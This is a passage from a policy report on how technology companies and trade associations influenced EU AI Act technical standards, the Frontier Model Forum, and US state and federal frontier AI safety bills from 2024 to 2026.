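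Critics blame corporate pressure. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) describes the package as "backed by powerful corporations". LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the lobbying positions of big technology companies and their associations. Grouping companies with their associations makes sense for measuring the industry's overall influence, but it doesn't show which asked first or asked for more.

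## Who writes the technical standards behind the rules?

Unfinished technical standards gave the EU a practical reason to delay the AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems. A committee of experts drafts these standards, and a large company can get onto it in several ways. Trade associations play a smaller part on the committee than in consultations. The committee's current work doesn't cover frontier models, which come under the code of practice. The nearest thing to a standards body for those models is the Frontier Model Forum, in which six developers work out shared safety practices among themselves.

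### From request to legal effect

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system, but mostly does not specify what counts as enough. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail.

The process began in May 2023, when the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the work covers ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

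CEN and CENELEC gave the job to a joint committee called JTC 21, which they had set up in 2021. Experts join through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Each national body has its own "mirror committee", which agrees on the country's position. JTC 21's working groups draft the standards, and the experts in them speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries. The groups decide by consensus, which in standards bodies means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, not that everyone agrees.

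A finished draft goes to public enquiry. The national bodies have 12 weeks to collect comments and vote, and anyone can comment through them. Some organisations can also comment directly. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Substack writer adamleonsmith counts 17 with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The national bodies then normally hold a formal vote.

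The Commission then checks the standard against the Act. If it approves, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and from then on authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the law. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case. National governments and the European Parliament can still object to the standard.

| Stage | What a company can do | What a trade association can do |
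|---|---|---|
| National committee | Join in each country where it has a branch | Seek a place for its staff |
| Working groups | Send experts to draft and comment | Send experts too, if a national body accepts them |
| Public enquiry | Comment through national bodies | The same, or comment directly if it has liaison status |
| Formal vote | No vote | No vote |
| Commission's check | No formal role | No formal role |

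A company with many offices gains most from these rules. When only countries vote, an association gains little from speaking for hundreds of members, which is its main advantage elsewhere.

### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025) tried to reconstruct one. The researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee, added others whom colleagues described as members, and looked at conference biographies. They found 143 people.

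| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Most of the European companies had one representative each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each, and Amazon had two. At least two of the experts worked for the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which had fewer representatives than some individual companies.

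Corporate Europe Observatory's count of 143 committee members is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the membership at more than 200. If there were exactly 200 members, including all 143 in the count, companies and consultancies made up 39 per cent of the committee if none of the other 57 members worked for them, and 67.5 per cent if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertises their membership, but consultants looking for clients have more reason to advertise it than civil servants do.

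The Commission acknowledged in its response that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and defended this as natural for highly technical work. That acknowledgement was better evidence of an industry majority than the count itself. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched within JTC 21 in March 2025 had shown that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

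The membership may have changed, or industry experts may have been less likely to answer. How to read the results also depends heavily on who the independents are, since they could include self-employed consultants with corporate clients. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders can't check them.

Headcounts are a rough guide to influence. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

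### One company in several delegations

A company with branches in several European countries can join the national standards body in each. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, described an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who sat in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert reported seeing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realising that "they all have the same line manager".

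These are recollections, and without public minutes outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The few public national membership lists make it plausible. Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Microsoft are all members of both the French and British AI committees. Corporate Europe Observatory says Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's.

A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, and can't replace it with an employer's. But the employer may have helped shape that position at home, and its influence is then very hard to trace. A letter from TechNet comes from a known technology lobby, while participants in a JTC 21 meeting hear an expert's name and country. Consultants don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

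Associations can have real influence where they hold an official role. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded body that represents small companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Neither has a vote, and both have limited money. The Commission gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

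### The fight over quality management

The best evidence on whether companies changed the content of the standards concerns quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to ensure its systems meet the law. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered AI management. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

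In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert warned that the international definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing what it had to. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

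Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged would have softened the duty in the Act, so the push for it was an attempt at dilution, which failed, at least in its full form. The companies were well placed in the committee but didn't get the text they reportedly wanted. The Commission's power to deny a standard legal effect probably mattered a great deal, because companies would gain little from a standard that gave them no presumption of compliance. But the account of who pushed for adoption comes from one unnamed expert and doesn't separate Microsoft's requests from those of other companies or of associations.

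The replacement, EN 18286, is the first finished standard written to support the Act. Its enquiry ended in January 2026 and its formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the standard took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

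The other standards are further behind. The risk management standard, which bears more directly on safety, reached public enquiry only in May 2026, according to the date on CEN-CENELEC's draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026). Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still lists it among 35 JTC 21 documents in development. The whole set was originally due in April 2025, and a Council of the EU working paper shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026.

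To catch up, CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the standard's next version. A consumer group that spotted a missing safeguard at the enquiry stage might then have to wait for that version. So might a company that found a duty too strict, but a company with its own expert in the drafting group could have raised the problem earlier.

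The Commission also moved its own check of the standards to an earlier stage. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials would assess every requested standard before it went to public enquiry.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the committee's minutes, and to ensure a better balance of interests.

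The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content of standards or how CEN and CENELEC produced them. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho called this position difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

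CEN and CENELEC replied that their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, but that the public enquiry is open to everyone. They added that they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

The European Commission accepted that it had a central role. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers, and by February 2025 about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts. But it said that it held no list of the experts' affiliations, and that a draft is not EU law until it is cited in the Official Journal. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against copying the rules in full, but a weak one against disclosure, because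 consultants could name their clients and stay on the committee.

Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had reviewed the substance of their work. She also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and suggested how. The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

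Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, propose a bigger change that would create two tracks, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Private standards bodies would keep handling standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. Where a standard affects fundamental rights or is politically contested, the Commission would preside over the drafting of "common specifications" in a more open process.

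Common specifications would give the public an institution to hold responsible, but they wouldn't necessarily reduce the influence of large companies. The Commission also oversaw the code of practice, and model providers had their own workshops with its drafters. The AI Act already allows common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It has since proposed a new law on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists common specifications and new transparency requirements among its subjects.

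### What the Frontier Model Forum adds

By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum's members control it, and no trade union, consumer group or government has a vote. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about the same as Microsoft's spending on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026.

The Forum publishes technical reports on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities, setting risk thresholds and using outside assessors. The reports are a useful introduction to how leading developers approach these problems. But members don't have to follow them, and no outside authority checks whether they do.

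In 2025 the Forum's members also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This may be the Forum's most valuable work, because a trick that gets past the safeguards of one company's model can often get past another's. But the exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share or what they change as a result.

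The Forum's narrow membership and its safety requirement for applicants should make it easier to agree on demanding practices. A broad association would have to persuade hundreds of companies that will never train a frontier model, and many of them would see little point in discussing tests for biological weapons risks.

It is harder to establish whether this raises anyone's standards. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and published frontier safety frameworks in February 2025, but a public promise to governments is a better explanation for the frameworks than membership. The month they joined, both companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising the British and South Korean governments to publish such frameworks. xAI, which was not a Forum member, also signed and released a draft framework in February 2025.

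Five of the Forum's six members signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta did not, which shows the limits of what the six companies can agree on. If the Forum had needed all six to accept the same binding text, it would have failed to produce one. The Forum can write guidance more easily than obligations, and on present evidence it mainly records and spreads what its members already do.

The Forum's voluntary guidance could still matter legally. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. The law doesn't name the Forum, but a developer could reasonably cite its reports. The guidance might then become the standard for judging whether a developer has been careful. Strict guidance would raise the minimum expected of companies outside the Forum, but companies could use lax guidance as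 a defence.

### When agreeing on safety may break the law

Competition law limits what the Forum, or any group of rivals, can agree to do. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. If six developers agreed not to release a model until outside evaluators had cleared it, they would reduce risk, but they would also be agreeing to limit what customers can buy.

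A safety motive doesn't automatically make an agreement among competitors legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, ruling that competitors can't decide for themselves that competition is bad for society.

The same law can protect safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler on technology to clean diesel exhaust. Their agreement included the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid, and they avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers who secretly agreed to test no more than the legal minimum would risk similar penalties.

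Antitrust law treats lobbying much more leniently. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1961, American companies have generally been free to campaign together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that they might not be allowed to agree on privately. This gives them a legal reason to lobby together and to keep their joint safety work voluntary. It also makes the Forum's guidance harder to interpret, because its looseness could reflect lawyers' caution as much as members' reluctance.

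Companies have mostly responded by making separate commitments. Each publishes its own safety framework and decides for itself when to delay a model. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, and neither can ask the other to promise to wait without risking an antitrust violation. This is the argument for the antitrust exemption that AI companies requested in 2026, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging".

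Authorities have been more accepting of narrower cooperation. In 2014 the American competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. EU guidelines are generally favourable to technical standards when anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and access is on fair terms. JTC 21 meets the first condition more easily than the Forum, which chooses its members. Failing to meet it doesn't make the Forum's work illegal, but the companies would have to justify that work by its particular effects.

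An exemption could follow the same lines, covering test results, security flaws and serious incidents but excluding prices, customers and commercial plans. It could also require the companies to admit any developer that met published safety conditions, which would address much of the worry about shutting out rivals. Joint pauses are harder to exempt because their purpose is to restrict output. A public authority would probably have to approve each one and decide when it ended.

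## How did companies and associations act on American frontier AI bills?

Antitrust law leaves American developers free to ask legislators for safety rules, alone or together. Between 2024 and 2026 they had five state measures to respond to, two in California and one each in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. We can compare companies and associations more closely here than in most lobbying, because both wrote letters on the same bills and legislative staff sometimes recorded why a text changed. The associations nearly always asked for weaker duties. Individual companies often did too, but Anthropic also backed two of the measures while other developers stayed quiet or objected.

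### SB 1047: amendments or a veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and submit their safeguards to outside audits, according to a July 2025 analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee developers.

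Associations opposed the bill early on. In May 2024 SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, published a coalition letter whose signatories wanted the federal government to handle AI safety. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" and asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. A few days later, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced another coalition letter, which NetChoice signed.

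The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the fullest statement on 6 September, when it asked for a veto on behalf of 14 groups, including CCIA and TechNet. Their main complaint was that a developer might be liable for harm from a model that someone else had built on top of its own. They compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car. They also objected that cloud companies would have to collect data on customers and predict which of them meant to train a large model.

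The signatories overstated some of their objections. They wrote that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", but elsewhere in the letter they discussed its actual standard, "reasonable care", which is much easier to meet. Their argument that computing power and cost are poor measures of danger was stronger, since a cheaper and more efficient model could fall outside the law and still cause great harm.

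Companies were divided over SB 1047. The Future of Life Institute records that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Among other things, OpenAI objected to outside evaluation and incident reporting. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill in a post on X.

In July 2024 Anthropic told legislators it would support the bill if they amended it. Among other changes, it wanted to stop the state from penalising developers before any harm had occurred, and to drop a planned agency for frontier models. In August Wiener accepted much of what it asked for. The amended bill limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, replaced the agency with a smaller board, and removed criminal penalties for lying to the state. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

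These changes weakened the duties and the penalties, so by the tests used here Anthropic diluted the bill. The associations treated the amendments as trivial and told Newsom that "there was no fixing this bill". A company that weakens a bill and then helps it pass may leave the public better protected than an association that wants no bill. Comparing drafts alone would still make Anthropic look like the more harmful lobbyist, because a request for a veto doesn't change the text.

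Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Google, Meta, OpenAI and dozens of associations had opposed the bill, so the veto can't show whether companies or associations mattered more. Newsom also had his own doubts. He had warned against over-regulation at a Berkeley symposium months earlier, and the California Chamber of Commerce quoted that warning in its letter. In his veto message, he accepted the need for safety rules but wanted them based on better evidence about what AI systems can do. He also appointed experts to advise on next steps.

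### SB 53: the audit that came and went

Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, relied mainly on transparency. Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The law would not specify how safe a model had to be.

Lawmakers first made SB 53 stricter and later weakened it. In June 2025, Newsom's experts recommended outside assessment of developers' safety practices. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments based on their report, including yearly outside audits from 2030 and a duty to report imminent threats within 24 hours. The amendments also exempted developers with annual revenue below $100 million to protect start-ups. Lawmakers also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and none of these changes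 required pressure from industry.

On 21 August BSA wrote to another committee to oppose the bill. It said the audits were too early because the auditing industry was immature and had no agreed standards, and it recommended internal assessments instead. It also worried that the incident reporting rules would make a developer report "unauthorized access" if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights, even if the employee changed nothing.

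Lawmakers amended the bill on 5 September, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) published a new analysis for a hearing six days later. The table compares the summer and amended texts on five points.

| Provision | Summer text | BSA's August letter | September text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | Premature | None |
| Unauthorised access to model weights | Always reportable | Should not cover harmless errors | Reportable only after death or injury |
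| A model reaching a dangerous capability for the first time | Reportable | Too vague | Not reportable |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | Unreasonable | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | No comment | $1 million |

The second change went well beyond the problem BSA described. Lawmakers could have exempted clerical errors and still required developers to report deliberate theft. Under the September text, a developer would not have to report that a criminal gang or foreign government had stolen a model's weights unless someone was hurt. Less than a year later, BSA cited the theft of weights to senators as an example of what a federal reporting duty might cover.

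The committee's staff wrote that SB 53 had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Officials seldom explain a change so directly. All nine organisations registered at the time as opposing the bill, or opposing it unless amended, were associations. Anthropic, a supporter, was the only frontier developer registered on either side. This is the best evidence in the American cases that collective lobbying weakened a safety provision.

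Even so, the analysis doesn't show which association won which change, and it leaves out private conversations, in which a developer could have asked for the same cuts without registering a position. One change on the staff's list also went against what some associations had requested. The September text raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more developers from the full set of duties. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet had complained that the bill ignored small developers, which they said could also build dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek.

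The three associations' objection to thresholds based on a developer's size seemed to call for a stronger rule. They had a point, and Newsom's experts had given the same warning. But large companies would gain if their smaller rivals had to bear the same costs, and a bill that covered start-ups would have attracted many more opponents. The other requests in the letter would have weakened the rules. The associations wanted 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, more flexibility on incident reports, and no special protection for AI whistleblowers. They still thought $1 million was too high a penalty for what might be a paperwork error.

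Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the amendments. In its letter, it favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and argued that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. It acknowledged that it and several rivals already did what the bill would require. The endorsement was useful to Wiener but required little of Anthropic, because the company waited until the audits had been removed and did not ask for them to be restored.

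The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, and it became law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. Both bills required large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents, but the RAISE Act gave them 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Its fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also protected contractors who reported problems, a group California dropped from SB 53's protections in September.

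Tech:NYC, CCIA and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, opposed New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Life Institute also mentions an industry group with ties to Google, which argued that the act could conflict with federal policy. It lists no position for Anthropic or OpenAI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. She kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. California had already settled on $1 million, so New York may have copied that compromise without much pressure from its own lobbyists.

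Illinois went further with its law, SB 315, by requiring an outside audit every year (Greg Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own safety rules and made the disclosures the law requires. This is close to the duty California removed in 2025, but a developer with undemanding rules could pass the audit easily.

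The Massachusetts Senate tried to close that gap in July 2026. Its proposal keeps a yearly compliance audit and adds a separate review of each leading developer's frontier models at least once every 120 days. Outside evaluators would judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever the developer's own rules said. The public would see the findings, but the state could not use them to halt development.

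Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred a uniform standard based on the Illinois law. Donnie Fowler, who runs its state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could improve cybersecurity. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google on OpenAI's side.

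Fowler's comparison is fair about cost, but an inspector who checks only brake lights won't notice an engine that is about to explode. A better objection would be that four months is too short for a serious evaluation, or that there are too few qualified evaluators. BSA had made the second argument a year earlier about California's much lighter audits.

The Massachusetts proposal has not become law. The Senate added it to a $575.4 million economic development bill, along with a disputed change to a voter-approved tax rebate law, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House had passed its own version 148 to 2 with no rules on frontier AI, and Governor Maura Healey had not proposed any either. Simon Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reports that six negotiators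 from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. The negotiators include Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

In early December the bill was one of 12 that the chambers were still negotiating. It will die if they don't agree by 5 January 2027. If it does, the cause could be AI lobbying, the tax rebate or a shortage of time, and the vote records won't show which.

In the table below, a dash means that the sources named here give no association's position.

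| Measure | Main duty | Frontier developers | Associations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safety protocols, shutdown ability and outside audits | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed; Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments | California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet and others asked for a veto | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | Anthropic supported | BSA and Chamber of Progress opposed; CCIA and TechNet opposed unless amended | Law, without audits |
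| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Meta opposed through groups, according to the Future of Life Institute | Tech:NYC, CCIA and the AI Alliance opposed | Law, with lower fines |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Yearly outside audit of compliance | OpenAI wants other states to follow it | – | Law |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal (2026) | Outside review of catastrophic risk every 120 days | Anthropic supports; OpenAI and Google are on the other side | – | Undecided |

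### Why did some members stay quiet?

Google opposed SB 1047 but left the response to SB 53 to TechNet. Meta took no public position on SB 53 and opposed RAISE through groups. OpenAI also took no position on SB 53, but it belonged to BSA, which opposed the bill outright.

These companies may have been protecting their reputations, and Meta's part in the opposition to RAISE was harder to see than a letter from Meta would have been. But Google and Meta had both fought SB 1047 in their own names a year earlier. Meta also openly supported federal preemption in 2025 and publicly refused to sign the EU's code of practice, so it had little to gain from hiding its dislike of a New York bill.

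The idea of compromise among members fits TechNet a little better. It opposed SB 53 unless amended, a milder position than BSA's, and signed a joint letter thanking Wiener for "meaningful improvements". TechNet may have been balancing members that disliked the bill against others that could accept it. Anthropic is also a member, but TechNet's announcements are undated, so it may have joined later. If it was already a member, TechNet clearly didn't need every member's consent. TechNet may also have been milder simply because SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, which it had wanted vetoed.

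The division of work between companies and their associations probably explains most of the companies' silence on SB 53. If Anthropic's description of its rivals' practices is right, the bill would have required little that Google wasn't already doing, so Google had no urgent reason to write. The associations had wider concerns. They asked for time to correct violations and for no special whistleblower rules, which would make sense for almost any business regulation, and a precedent set in AI could later be applied to members that will never train a frontier model. They also have staff for this work. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, by CCIA's count, and few companies would want to answer each one separately.

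In 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to "harmonize" its rules with federal and global ones instead of adding its own. The September text of SB 53 partly met this request by letting a state office accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard. OpenAI may have helped bring that about, but associations had also been asking for consistency with federal policy.

BSA's letter does not reliably show what OpenAI wanted. In August 2025, BSA thought that audits starting in 2030 would come too soon, but a year later OpenAI was recommending a state law with yearly audits. Either OpenAI had always been more willing to accept audits than BSA, its trade association, or it changed its mind when Massachusetts proposed something it liked less.

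Emails to the governor's office or the associations' minutes could settle some of these questions. If Google's staff had privately urged Newsom to veto SB 53, it would be much more plausible that Google was concealing its opposition. If TechNet's members never discussed the bill in detail, its staff were mostly responsible for its opposition. Researchers can request state officials' emails under public records laws, but the minutes are private.

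### Companies that pulled both ways

Anthropic weakened SB 1047, supported SB 53 after others had weakened it, and then backed the strictest of the five measures in Massachusetts. Its preferences may have changed as the technology advanced. Or it may have wanted a moderately strict law throughout, and so weakened a bill it thought went too far and supported a milder one. The Massachusetts endorsement is harder to explain that way, because reviews every 120 days would be a substantial burden on Anthropic itself.

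But those costs will arise only if the proposal passes, and a company risks little by praising a bill with uncertain prospects. Legislators learn more from a company's reaction to an amendment that would hurt it. If Anthropic had threatened to withdraw its support for SB 53 unless legislators restored the audits, its commitment to outside checking would have been much clearer.

OpenAI also changed its position, from opposing SB 1047's audits in 2024 to recommending Illinois's in 2026. Its advice would strengthen safety rules in a state that would otherwise have no law, but in Massachusetts it would weaken the Senate's text. OpenAI's case for uniform rules is reasonable, since a developer releases one model for the whole country, but the rules would be just as uniform if every state copied the Massachusetts Senate's text.

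Apart from the complaint about small developers, no association in these cases asked a state for a tougher duty. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill therefore set it apart from the associations, but also from the other companies. Google and OpenAI took positions on both SB 1047 and the Massachusetts bill that an association could easily have taken.

### The campaign for one national rule

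Most of the industry wants federal preemption of state AI laws, and OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for it in 2025. Anthropic opposed that year's attempts to block state laws, but when it endorsed SB 53 it wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level".

CCIA has argued for preemption mainly on cost. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption by companies. So more than nine-tenths of the saving depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions are right, a fiscal estimate doesn't measure whether the state laws prevent serious harm. Wagener's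 count of state bills also includes every kind of AI bill, and only a few of them concern frontier models.

The campaign has mostly failed in legislatures. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In May 2026 CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

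The White House has been more receptive. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the request the same day.

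Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It was the first serious attempt to combine preemption with safety duties, and it covered developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their duties would have included independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, the bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations in risk transparency, audits or incident reporting.

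Safety groups objected to that sort of exchange. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations demanded that, at a minimum, the government rather than companies set binding safety standards, independent evaluation be compulsory, and states remain free to go further. They urged Congress not to trade away strong state laws for "weaker federal standards".

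### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft is an unusually good source on lobbying by an individual company because it gives the exact wording Anthropic proposed. It was also weaker in important respects than the FRONTIER Act, as Shakeel Hashim (2026) argued three days later in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

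The draft required outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it set no standards for these evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That seems likely, because a developer would choose its own evaluator and would have a strong incentive to avoid a demanding one. Even under the draft's payment rule, an evaluator could be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

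Under Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block a dangerous model, and no other agency could have suspended one, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would have decided without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

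The draft would also have displaced state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. It would still have added a national safety provision that California lacks, since California requires no outside evaluation. But Anthropic's own draft would apparently have overridden the Massachusetts reviews that the company had praised in the summer. The Commerce Department could not have filled this gap later, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

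Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Hashim credits it with good rules on developers' security and provisions covering models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a public post. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the post at length. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's published ideas as legislative text, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He said Anthropic would rewrite the section on preemption to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also wrote that the thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

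Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but also to apply "a meaningful standard" so that officials could not abuse the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI accidents could be irreversible. He adds that the government had already done roughly this to an Anthropic model, Fable 5, without a formal procedure. That experience gives Anthropic an understandable reason to want judges involved, but it doesn't justify telling those judges to consider only the harm of blocking a model.

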